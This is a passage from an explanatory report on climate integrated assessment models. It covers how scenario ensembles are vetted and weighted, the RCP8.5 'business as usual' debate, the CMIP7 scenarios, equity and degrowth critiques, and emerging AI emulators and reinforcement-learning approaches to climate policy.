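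Vetting mostly catches technical problems. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks for the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, which covered whether a scenario had all the necessary variables, ran to 2100 and matched observed data for recent years. The IPCC also left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions were practically identical, but kept them for other purposes. It made similar case-by-case decisions for its sixth assessment report. These precautions are sensible, but a scenario with a poor estimate of what solar power will cost in 2050 can still pass them, and they don't balance the number of scenarios from each model.

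The collection is also geographically uneven. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* (van de Ven, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) found that European developers contributed 66% of the scenarios in the fifth report, 75% in the report on 1.5°C and 71% in the sixth. It also found that in the sixth report, wind and solar power play a role 2.5 times as large in 2050 in European scenarios as in those from elsewhere, while nuclear power plays half as large a role, a result Pielke highlights in *The Secret Behind Europe's Outsized Influence in Climate Science and Policy*.

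Pielke suggests that this may reflect European values and biases. Van de Ven and colleagues also think that European policy and research funding may favour renewables. But wind and solar power have grown faster than modellers expected, and the European teams may have adjusted sooner, so the difference does not by itself show that their scenarios are worse. In either case, a user who averages the collection is mostly averaging European work.

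### Why medians and ranges mislead

The IPCC's summary for policymakers usually reports scenario results as a median with a range. To find out how much these results depend on who submitted scenarios, Sognnaes and Peters recalculated 27 of the reported numbers, leaving out one model or one study at a time. They concentrated on the 97 scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot, 41 of which come from the REMIND model.

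| Median result, compared with 2019 | 1.5°C, all models | 1.5°C, without REMIND | 2°C, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 21% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 16% |
| Cut in oil use by 2050 | 61% | 72% | 32% |

Removing one model changes the median for coal as much as switching from 1.5°C to 2°C scenarios. REMIND's scenarios tend to use less coal and gas but more oil than those of other models, and their emissions tend to fall more slowly at first and faster later. For 16 of the 27 results, the published median was closer to REMIND's median than to the median of all the other models combined.

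The median year in which total greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero is especially sensitive to which models and studies are included. The published median is 2098, but it becomes 2086 without MESSAGE, 2084 without the ENGAGE study, and some time after 2100 without REMIND. This is because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero before 2100, and many of the ENGAGE scenarios were not designed to. The median is the 49th scenario in order, so it is the second-last of the 50 that do.

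Stability can also be mistaken for agreement between models. The median year for net-zero carbon dioxide hardly moves when any one model is left out, because REMIND and MESSAGE both happen to lie close to the median. GCAM, POLES, C-ROADS and COFFEE give clearly different years but have too few scenarios to affect the result.

The mix of models can also distort comparisons between climate targets. REMIND is the most influential model among scenarios with limited overshoot of 1.5°C, and MESSAGE is the most influential among those with high overshoot. The medians of the two groups may therefore differ mainly because of differences between the models rather than overshoot.

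The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a range that covers 90% of them does not imply a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. The scenarios also answer different questions, such as what happens if renewables keep getting cheaper or what it costs to avoid overshoot. Part of the spread comes from these different questions and would remain even if everyone agreed about how the world works. Results from some models and studies fall entirely outside the published ranges but may be just as relevant.

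### Can better weights fix the problem?

The simplest correction is to give each model equal weight, however many scenarios it supplied. The median cut in coal then falls from 95% to 83%, and the cut in emissions by 2030 rises from 43% to 45%. One could equally well give each study the same weight, but the median year of net-zero greenhouse gases would then be 2085, rather than after 2100 as it is when models have equal weight.

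When too many pensioners answer a survey, pollsters can correct for it because they know how many pensioners the country has. Researchers can't correct a set of scenarios in the same way because, as Sognnaes and Peters point out, nobody knows what the scenarios should represent. It could be everything researchers have published, or every plausible future, including those no one has modelled. Climate scientists can give more weight to models that reproduce past observations well, but IAM researchers have no agreed measure of performance.

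Beath and colleagues propose a more elaborate formula:

weight = relevance × quality ÷ similarity

Users set the first two factors, between 0 and 1, according to their question and standards. The third is at least 1 and grows when the collection contains many scenarios like the one being weighted. To measure similarity, the researchers considered 15 variables, including emissions, the carbon price and energy sources, and used eight of them for the main results. When they weighted the 1.5°C scenarios by similarity alone, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088, while the year for net-zero carbon dioxide barely changed. Median carbon capture in 2070 rose by 13%.

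The formula's main advantage is that it makes users state choices they previously made case by case. It cannot supply scenarios that nobody has run. It also favours unusual scenarios, which may draw attention to neglected ideas or give too much weight to barely realistic technology. Beath and colleagues warn that people with an interest in the outcome could choose weights to suit a preferred story. Publishing the results under several sets of weights would make that harder to hide.

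The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* says that the collection for the IPCC's seventh report will keep all submitted scenarios, though some may be flagged as unfit for a particular purpose. This should make exclusions easier to see. It does not settle how the report's authors will summarise the rest. Sognnaes and Peters would prefer the authors to rely less on medians, and recommend giving the full range of results, explaining which assumptions produce the differences and reading the original studies.

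### Testing models against the past

Researchers need to compare models with events to learn whether they are right, because no weighting scheme can show that. The older scenarios now allow some comparisons. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* checked the IPCC's scenario sets from 1992 and 2000 against later data. All the major projections had emissions per dollar of output falling, but the world figure rose early this century, largely because of unexpected economic growth in Russia, China and other parts of Asia.

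Modellers have also had to change their technology assumptions because carbon capture has progressed slowly while solar and wind power have grown rapidly, as CICERO's *How has climate policy and technology affected the transformation* explains. Van de Ven and colleagues found that newer scenarios for 1.5°C and 2°C rely more on wind and solar power, and less on coal, nuclear power, bioenergy and carbon capture.

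The estimated cost of meeting the targets has stayed about the same, although the world has used up some 400 billion tonnes of its carbon budget since 2010. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the earlier scenarios made ambitious policy look harder and more expensive than current ones do. Pielke takes the same result as a sign that modellers can make almost any target look achievable. Solar power has become cheaper, which supports the first explanation, but comparing two generations of scenarios cannot rule out the second.

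A failed projection also does not show whether the inputs or the model's equations were wrong. If the economy grew faster than a scenario assumed, the equations may still be sound. A historical simulation can separate the two kinds of error. Researchers start the model in the past, feed in actual growth and prices, and check whether it reproduces outcomes they did not use to set it up. Wilson and colleagues describe such tests for energy use in American buildings from 1995 to 2010, India's response to rising oil prices from 2003 to 2006, and energy for transport in Western Europe from 1970 to 2003. Each test led the modellers to revise some assumptions.

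These tests covered parts of models over a few years or decades. A good fit would also be less reassuring than it is for a climate model, for several reasons:

- Errors can cancel. If a model has output 10% too low and emissions per dollar 11% too high, its emissions will look almost perfect.
- Physical laws stay the same, but people's preferences and institutions change, and climate policy is meant to change them.
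- A least-cost pathway describes what an efficient world would do, so a difference from history may only show that the real world was inefficient.
- Few countries collected energy data systematically before the 1970s.

Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend combining eight methods to evaluate IAMs. Three use observations: historical simulations, checks against recent trends, and comparison with patterns that recur in history. The other five are comparison with simpler models, comparison among IAMs, diagnostic indicators, sensitivity analysis, and documentation and review. Wilson and colleagues judge a model by whether it is appropriate, interpretable, verifiable, credible and useful. They say that evaluation does not make IAMs more reliable at predicting the future, because IAMs are not meant to predict it.

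Many modellers would respond to criticism of relying on agreement and medians by saying that they compare models to explain why results differ, not to determine which results are true. A well-known saying in the field is that modelling is for "insights, not numbers". This fairly describes the carbon-tax experiments and the inequality study, which traced differences to specific assumptions about land, markets and damage. It is a weaker defence of the IPCC's summary, which gives emission cuts to the nearest percentage point. In 2022 governments wrote one of those numbers, the 43% cut by 2030, into the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan.

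## Who can challenge the models, and what challenges have changed

Most people who depend on IAM results will never run a model or join an intercomparison, but they can still object to the scenarios. Critics have argued that the highest-emissions baseline was unrealistic, that the scenarios leave poor regions poor, and that nearly all of them assume continued economic growth. Criticism of the baseline led modellers to replace it. Criticism about fairness and growth has led to research plans and experimental scenarios, but has hardly changed the standard scenarios.

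### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, assumed that there would be no climate policy, that carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and that coal use would increase fivefold. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* why this seemed possible when the scenario came out in 2011. World emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost 50%, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

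Even then, RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published baselines. Some other baselines had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, without assuming any climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", much as earlier researchers had treated IS92a as the expected future. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

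The first detailed criticism came in 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that modellers had relied on estimates of all the coal in the ground, including coal that may never be mineable. They called scenarios like RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely". According to *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the conservative American think tank AEI, climate scientists largely ignored the paper at first. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters reached a wider audience with a comment in *Nature*, in which they asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

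These critics compared published scenarios with statistics on coal, emissions and energy prices, so unlike Keepin, they did not need a model's input files. Knowing which assumptions mattered still took expertise.

### The defence of high-end studies

Some scientists defended RCP8.5 as realistic. A 2020 paper by Schwalm and colleagues, as summarised by TABLE, a website on food and environmental debates, found that RCP8.5 matched cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 better than the other three pathways did. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the cumulative total includes the rapid growth before the early 2010s, and yearly emissions have since been closer to RCP4.5.

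Other scientists argued that a scenario can be useful without being likely. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variability, and climate modellers also run experiments in which carbon dioxide quadruples instantly. In a letter in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), a researcher at Columbia University and NASA described using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the planet passes successive temperature thresholds. This is a good defence of using RCP8.5 to research climate physics, but it does not justify using the scenario to estimate crop losses in 2090 and presenting them as the cost of doing nothing, because that cost depends on how likely the emissions are.

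The letters were replies to *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021), which had called the misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity in the twenty-first century". Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, answered that the developers had been open about the scenario's limits and that researchers needed a no-policy case for comparison. They conceded that calling this case "business as usual" was imprecise, and the Columbia researcher called it "sloppy wording". Gavin Schmidt had already accepted dropping the label in *BAU wow wow* (2020), but thought this would change little of substance.

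The critics were right about the label, since even some defenders of the scenario gave that label up. The charge about integrity is harder to support, because the developers had published their assumptions and anyone could check them.

### The 2026 scenarios

Every six to seven years, climate-modelling centres run a common set of scenarios as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the new round, whose results will inform the IPCC's seventh report. The table shows four of them and the previous highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, with figures from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026).

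| Scenario | Main assumption | Net CO2 in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (previous set) | No climate policy, rapid growth on fossil fuels | 126 | 4.6°C |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 stay as they are | 34 | 2.9°C |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C |
| Very low | Overshoot of 1.5°C is as small as plausible | −6 | 1.6°C |

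In the other three scenarios, the world cuts emissions late and then quickly.

Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They set emissions in the High scenario as high as they considered plausible. In it, nationalism and trade barriers lead countries to abandon climate policy, and material shortages could stop clean energy from getting cheaper.

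They acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement. The High scenario still uses far more fossil fuel than today's known reserves, though less than the estimated total resources, so it partly depends on the kind of estimate that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised. It also leaves out the effects of climate change on the economy, which would be largest at high warming.

The new scenario set has no baseline without climate policy. The Medium scenario serves as a benchmark, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say users should not treat it as the most likely future. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios because the methods for doing so depend on judgements that researchers do not widely share. Users may well treat Medium as a forecast anyway, as many did with RCP8.5.

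The top scenario has fallen partly because of real progress and partly because its starting point was exaggerated. Hausfather and colleagues compare Medium with the average of the baselines in the IPCC's sixth report, which leads to about 3.5°C of warming. By this measure, policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, less than half the gap between SSP5-8.5 and Medium. The estimate has the same weakness as the IPCC's medians, because nobody chose those baselines to be a representative sample. But Climate Action Tracker has also lowered its projection of warming under existing policies, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

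Research on extreme warming is still needed. If emissions follow the High scenario, warming has about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

### Income and energy gaps in the scenarios

Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, who are based in India, analysed 556 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C and 2°C in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). The scenarios divide the world into ten regions, and in all 556, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions persist in 2050. Developed countries also use more fossil fuel per person than developing countries, while developing countries remove more carbon dioxide.

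Poor regions can keep growing while the income gap persists. Suppose that income per person in a poor region starts at $2,500 and grows by 5% a year, while in a rich region it starts at $50,000 and grows by 1.5%. After 30 years the incomes are about $10,800 and $78,200. The ratio has fallen from 20 to about 7, but the gap in dollars has widened from $47,500 to about $67,300. A modeller who calls this convergence and a critic who calls it lasting inequality are both correct.

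The inequalities in the scenarios have more than one source. Income growth is largely an assumption from the social storylines, while the location of emission cuts and carbon removal results from the search for the lowest cost. In some models, Negishi weights also remove any reason to redistribute income. Changing the storylines would therefore not be enough to share the work of cutting emissions more fairly.

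The analysis required the IPCC's scenario database and knowledge of its variables, but not a model. It also appeared outside academic journals, in the briefing *Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023), which came out through the Third World Network, and in a poster presented to the UN climate body, *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios* (Jayaraman and Kanitkar). The poster describes equity as "completely absent" from the scenarios, which is slightly too strong because a minority included transfers of emission permits between regions. *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (Kanitkar and Jayaraman, 2025) extends the criticism to hunger and the sharing of the remaining carbon budget.

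Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that these concerns are very important but outside the purpose of their scenarios. A climate model responds to the world's total carbon dioxide emissions, wherever they occur, so other researchers can combine the same climate results with a fairer distribution of income and effort.

This is sound as physics but does not fully answer the criticism. In a published review of a draft of *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the climate scientist Nathan Gillett objected that it seemed to "sidestep" questions of justice. He pointed out that discount rates and assumptions about land for carbon removal affect when emissions fall, and therefore the climate. He also warned that choosing a scenario with a lot of BECCS sends governments a message, even if the modellers do not intend one. The modellers added a passage on discount rates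 and the location of emission cuts but no scenario about fairness, and none of the seven scenarios uses the storyline about inequality.

Other modellers have accepted more of the criticism. Researchers from several IAM teams contributed to *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that models tend to minimise cost when a storyline does not specify how countries share the effort, although the models could include rules for sharing it. It calls for future scenarios to specify different efforts for different countries and the flows of finance between them, and for people from underrepresented regions to help design the scenarios.

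In an earlier article in *Science*, Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues took the investment that least-cost scenarios require and calculated each region's fair share of the cost. Their method gives negotiators figures they can use now and separates where investment takes place from who pays for it. But it leaves the underlying scenarios unchanged, including their income gaps.

### Scenarios without growth

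Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to deliberately reduce less necessary production while protecting people's well-being. Their case for including this in scenarios starts from a simple identity:

emissions = output × emissions per unit of output

To halve emissions in ten years, the world must cut them by 6.7% a year. If output grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by 9.4% a year. With no growth, they must fall by 6.7%, and if output shrinks by 1% a year, by 5.8%. Lower growth therefore reduces the need for rapid technological change and carbon removal but does not come close to eliminating it, since emissions per unit of output had fallen by only 1% to 2% a year before RCP2.6.

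In *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, Keyßer and Lenzen (2021) used a simplified model of fuel, energy and emissions to compare degrowth futures with ones that rely on technology. They found that degrowth reduced several risks, including dependence on large-scale carbon removal, but that its political feasibility remained a serious challenge. Their model was too simple to show how a shrinking economy would affect jobs, public debt or investment in clean energy.

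Degrowth is difficult to test in established IAMs because growth is built into them. In most, more consumption always increases welfare, so a planned reduction counts as a loss however well people live. *Integrated assessment modelling of degrowth scenarios for Australia* (Li, Keyßer and colleagues, 2023) removed this assumption from MESSAGE. The revised model could represent falling production and energy use, but not redistribution or how people would obtain essential services. The experiment required access to the model's code and the skill to rewrite its objective.

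Critics of degrowth object that voters are unlikely to support a long planned contraction and that poor countries still need growth. Supporters answer that the cuts would apply to rich countries, and that modellers readily include BECCS on a scale nobody has achieved. This complaint about double standards is fair, but it only justifies testing degrowth, not assuming that it would work. The evidence is also limited. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) examined 561 studies and classed almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis.

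Modellers have been more willing to assume cuts in energy use than cuts in economic output. In *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target*, Grubler, Wilson and colleagues (2018) modelled a world that cuts its final energy use by about 40% by 2050 while incomes rise, and meets the target without BECCS. The IPCC featured the scenario in its report on 1.5 °C. Pachauri and colleagues acknowledge that modellers often don't challenge the assumption of continuous growth.

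| Question | High baseline | Fairness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised it? | Energy and climate researchers | Researchers in India | Ecological economists and other sustainability researchers |
| What did it take? | Published scenarios and energy statistics | The IPCC's database | A simple model, later the code of MESSAGE |
| How did modellers answer? | Defended high-end research but accepted that emissions had diverged | Accepted the concern and left it to other studies | Explored lower energy use |
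| What changed? | Lower top scenario and no baseline without policy | New text, a research agenda and fair-share calculations | Experiments outside the standard set |

New data increasingly contradicted RCP8.5, which helped its critics, and modellers could respond by replacing one scenario. Emissions data cannot show how much income a region ought to have, however, and a scenario without growth may require a different objective. The RCP8.5 critics' position in the field probably helped them too. Peters has long worked on emissions scenarios, and Van Vuuren and colleagues cite his comment with Hausfather as a reason for the change.

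### When criticism becomes a political weapon

In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. It said the scenario assumed more coal than people could recover and scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Both statements reflected published criticism. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a plan for Trump's second term, had already urged the government to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios".

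In May 2026, Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had not developed RCP8.5 and had made no such admission. The post also did not mention that the new scenarios, while lowering the top of the range, show that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. Hausfather and colleagues note that the High scenario assumes a rollback of climate policy, which Trump's administration supports.

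Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls such accounts "bad faith" and describes the revision as normal updating. Regular updates are normal, but this was the first to lower the top of the range. The highest scenarios in the three previous rounds all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming. Treating the revision as routine hides the fact that the critics made a valid point.

Critics' motives are a poor guide to whether their claims are correct. CEI's *RCP8.5*, from an advocacy group that opposes climate regulation, reports that total emissions in the new top scenario are 53% lower than in SSP5-8.5. Hausfather's analysis also finds a reduction of about half. Pielke and Ritchie noted in 2021 that such groups were citing the misuse of RCP8.5 to discredit climate science as a whole. Correcting the label sooner would have given those groups less to cite.

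A more useful test is whether the critic has identified an assumption that others can check, and whether any correction would satisfy the critic. The criticism of assumed coal use meets both conditions. The claim that one unlikely scenario discredits all climate projections does not, because replacing the scenario would not answer it. It also matters whether the critic is consistent. The administration that objected to an improbable scenario also withdrew the government's estimates of climate damage without replacing them.

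Modellers can also hinder careful criticism more than careless criticism. Until 1 September 2026, an embargo prohibited anyone from publishing analysis of the new scenario data, even on social media. Pielke said he would respect the embargo and use only the data released with the April paper, but it did not stop false claims about what the scenarios meant.

### Procedures for disagreement

In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation working group for the IPCC's fifth report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose a way to handle disputes about values. They compare scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators. They argue that an assessment should map several policy routes, each with its goals, means, side effects and underlying value judgements. Governments can then reconsider a goal when they see what reaching it would involve. For example,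 if every route to a temperature limit needs BECCS on land that people use for food, governments might encourage people to change their diets, accept more warming or pay for faster emission cuts.

Mapping policy routes goes further than stating conditions, which is what Betz recommends, because critics can ask for a route that starts from different values. A map could show a degrowth route beside one with high growth and carbon removal. But someone still has to choose the routes and pay for the analysis, and governments may reject a map they dislike. The draft summary of Edenhofer's own report included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, and governments removed them in 2014.

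Participatory modelling involves affected people earlier, while modellers are still choosing the question and assumptions. *Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Pickering, an English town that often flooded. Scientists and residents built a model together and used it to explore storing water upstream behind many small barriers instead of building flood walls in the town. A later government-funded scheme included upstream storage. The case is good evidence that participation can change which options people examine, but it comes from one town whose residents knew the river. RAINS is the closest international example, since national experts could check their own countries' data.

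Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed about 2,000 people who negotiated as countries and tested their pledges in a finished model, the simple climate policy model C-ROADS. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change and were more motivated to act. But the study compared answers before and after a session, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role-play. It also doesn't show that participants could challenge the model's assumptions.

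Kaufman and Bataille (2025), in *Avoiding misuses of energy-economic modelling in climate policymaking*, recommend asking less of models in the first place. They describe three misuses:

- **Looking too far ahead.** Kaufman and Bataille call the IPCC's range for the cost of a 2°C limit in 2050, 1.3% to 2.7% of world output, "effectively meaningless", because the models cannot represent how technology and behaviour will change by then.
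- **Leaving out too much.** An International Monetary Fund study found that green industrial policy pays off only under strict conditions, but its model omitted benefits such as avoiding mass job losses. Other studies promise millions of jobs and omit the costs of trade barriers.
- **Using too little detail.** Many models offered carbon capture as the only way to make deep cuts in emissions from steel, so action seemed decades away. More detailed studies found other methods, including hydrogen furnaces, and cheap savings of 25% to 30% from using materials better.

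They prefer short projections that governments check and revise as policies take effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, works this way. Governments have changed its timetable after regular reviews, and in 2016 they extended it to a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the government sets five-year carbon budgets 12 years in advance. An independent committee assesses progress, and the government must respond to its recommendations.

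Kaufman and Bataille chose only successes as examples, and other causes contributed to those successes, so they do not prove that repeated modelling works better. Short projections also cannot entirely replace long ones. Britain needs some view of 2050 to judge whether a five-year budget is on course for net zero, and someone planning a power station must consider several decades. But a wrong assumption about car sales over the next five years can become obvious before the next review, whereas critics of RCP8.5 waited nine years from the 2017 paper for a new top scenario.

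## How AI-built models for collective decisions work

Unlike the IAMs described so far, whose equations people wrote, an AI-built model gets most of its behaviour from training. It may learn from IAM scenarios, survey answers, the huge text collections used to train language models, or trial and error in a simulator. Five kinds are relevant to collective decisions, and they differ most in what researchers can check them against.

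| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What researchers check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulators and scenario generators | Technology costs, population and a carbon price, or only a climate category | Energy use and emissions up to 2100 | IAM results |
| Climate foundation model (proposed) | Observations, simulations and policy indicators | Climate projections, impacts and strategies | Undecided |
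| Policies from reinforcement learning | A simulator and a reward | A series of policy choices | Mostly the simulator itself |
| Simulated populations | A question and a description of a person or group | Answers, or the share of people giving each answer | Surveys of real people |
| AI forecasters | A question, background and recent news | A probability | Events |

### Learning from the IPCC's scenarios

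An emulator is a fast learned model that reproduces the outputs of a slower one. A process-based IAM can take between three minutes and eight hours to run one scenario, so exploring thousands of variations takes a lot of computing time. Scenario generators are closely related to emulators, but they produce new scenarios that resemble existing ones.

In *Using deep learning to generate key variables in global mitigation scenarios*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three scenario generators on the 1,202 scenarios that had received a climate assessment for the IPCC's sixth report. One was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each scenario into a short list of numbers and rebuild the scenario from them. A researcher can give it new numbers and a climate category, such as 1.5°C with limited overshoot, and get a scenario that no IAM has produced. The other two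 were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generators produced 30,000 synthetic scenarios.

Li and colleagues checked that the synthetic scenarios reproduced the distributions and correlations of the originals, and that their power-sector figures were physically consistent. The autoencoder scored best, with an accuracy of 0.98 on a test of how well the climate categories carried over. KAIST IAM Group's *Using Deep Learning to Generate Key Variables in Global Mitigation Scenarios* (2025), a summary from one of the institutions involved, calls the method a "proof-of-concept". The tests show that the synthetic scenarios imitate the originals well, but 30,000 of them contain no more evidence about the cost of solar power in 2050 than the 1,202 originals did.

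Consistency is also harder to achieve than these checks suggest. In *Machine Learning to Densify IAM Scenario Ensembles for Policy Insight*, Ray, Rogelj and Arcucci report early results from their own generator, where the vast majority of scenarios failed a simple check that the parts added up to the total. They say other generators, including the one by Li and colleagues, have also had consistency problems. An IAM passes this kind of check automatically because its equations require supply to meet demand, whereas a generator has to learn the rule from examples.

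*ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an emulator built for questions a government might have, such as what would happen if nuclear power became cheaper. A generator whose only input is the climate category cannot be used for such questions. The emulator takes 42 inputs, including population, economic output, the carbon price and the cost of each type of power station. The user also chooses a region and the family of IAMs to imitate. For each time step, the emulator returns nine figures: energy from coal, gas, oil, nuclear, solar and wind, and emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

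The training data came from 1,120 scenarios by 15 families of IAMs, divided into 23,462 series that each cover one region. Shin and colleagues trained three types of model on 80% of the series, used 10% for tuning and kept 10% for the test. They measured accuracy as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

An emulator scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it always gives the average. The best of the three scored 0.985. Once trained, the models take a second or less per scenario when run in batches.

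Part of that score is easy to get, because the test includes both single countries and the whole world, and even a simple linear model can tell large from small. The linear model scored 0.71 overall but only 0.31 on a set of world pathways for 2°C, where one of the learned models still scored 0.93, so the learned models capture much more than size. However, 98% of the test scenarios had another region of the same scenario in the training or tuning data, so the models have barely been tested on entirely new scenarios. Shin and colleagues leave that test to later work and warn against using inputs outside the range of the database.

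The emulator also suffers from the patchy documentation that Robertson and others have criticised. Only 24 of the 186 GCAM scenarios in the database reported enough inputs to be useful, and the emulators imitate GCAM poorly, with scores of 0.75 to 0.81. Some of what matters most in an IAM is missing. The discount rate is not among the 42 inputs, so a user cannot change it. Bioenergy is not among the nine outputs, so a user who raises the carbon price cannot see how much the resulting fall in emissions depends on BECCS.

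### One model for climate and society

Some researchers want to go further and join the separate models of climate, impacts and the economy in one learned system. Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research*, propose a climate foundation model, meaning a large model that learns from many kinds of data and can then perform many different tasks. Their design has five stages:

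1. Encoders convert each type of input, such as satellite observations, IAM runs or carbon prices, into lists of numbers.
2. A shared representation places these lists in a common space, so that the model can relate a heatwave to a change in electricity demand.
3. A router sends each task to the relevant expert modules.
4. The expert modules do the specialised work. Some could contain simplified physical equations instead of relying only on learned patterns.
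5. Decoders turn the results into usable outputs, such as a demand forecast or an adaptation plan.

To estimate how extreme heat will affect the power supply, for example, analysts currently must combine separate projections of temperature, building energy use, vulnerable groups and investment. The proposed model could reuse what it learned about heat and the power grid to answer a question about drought.

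Ou and colleagues identify the main difficulty when they ask, "What constitutes 'ground truth' in a counterfactual world?" Developers can correct a weather model by comparing its forecasts with the weather that follows, but they cannot observe what a rejected carbon tax would have done. Ou and colleagues add that researchers have rarely evaluated systematically what specific policies achieved, so there is little historical data to learn from.

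Developers could train the model on IAM results instead, as Li and colleagues did. This would provide many examples of untried policies, but the outcomes in those examples would depend on the IAMs' assumptions. Adding physical equations would keep the climate part realistic but wouldn't show how voters or investors respond to a tax.

The proposal comes largely from people who know IAMs well. Ou and Haewon McJeon also worked on the scenario generator, and McJeon and Alice Oh worked on ML-IAM. Another co-author, Alaa Al Khourdajie, wrote *Exploring climate futures with deep learning* (2025), a commentary on the generator's potential and limits. The group doesn't want to replace IAMs, and it calls the foundation model a "grand challenge for the coming decade".

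### Policies found by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. The program can practise on an IAM. It is given the state of the simulated world and chooses a carbon price or an investment, and the IAM calculates what follows. After many thousands of attempts, the program has a policy, which here means a rule for what to do in each situation.

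*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) argues for using several learning agents at once. Ordinary solvers often simplify the problem and return a single best path for a world with one shared goal. With several agents, each region can pursue its own interests, and researchers can study when cooperation breaks down. Researchers built RICE-N, a version of RICE with trade and negotiation, for such experiments. A government could also train one agent to represent itself and have the others imitate how real countries have behaved.

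The result depends on the reward, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues say is up to the modellers. Suppose policy A gives consumption of 100 and warming of 2.5°C, while policy B gives 97 and 1.8°C. If the reward is consumption minus 2 points per degree of warming, A scores higher, at 95 to 93.4. At 5 points per degree, B scores higher, at 88 to 87.5. The learning method is the same in both cases, and the simulator doesn't determine which penalty is right.

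A modeller can also reward the agent only for reaching a final goal, such as a world that counts as sustainable. This avoids putting a value on every degree of warming, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues warn that it may hide important detail. A path that reaches the goal by impoverishing one region could earn the same reward as one that reaches it without doing so. Rewarding only the final goal also makes learning harder, because the agent may have to take many costly steps before it receives any reward.

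Speed is another obstacle because training requires millions of calls to the simulator. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2026) replaced a simple climate model with a neural network trained on 20,000 emission pathways. The network calculates a year of warming about 1,000 times faster, with a typical error of roughly 0.0004°C. In the paper's game, regions decide how much to spend on clean energy, land use, adaptation and methane cuts. Their rewards depend on the costs of these measures and on climate damage.

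With four identical regions and one type of measure, agents trained on the network learned the same policies as agents trained on the original climate model. With ten different regions, training on the original was too slow, so Lassen and colleagues instead ran the emissions the agents had chosen through the original model, which ranked them in almost the same order as the network had. This is a sensible check, but it covers only the paths the agents took. If an error in the network had led them to miss a better policy, the check might not have revealed it.

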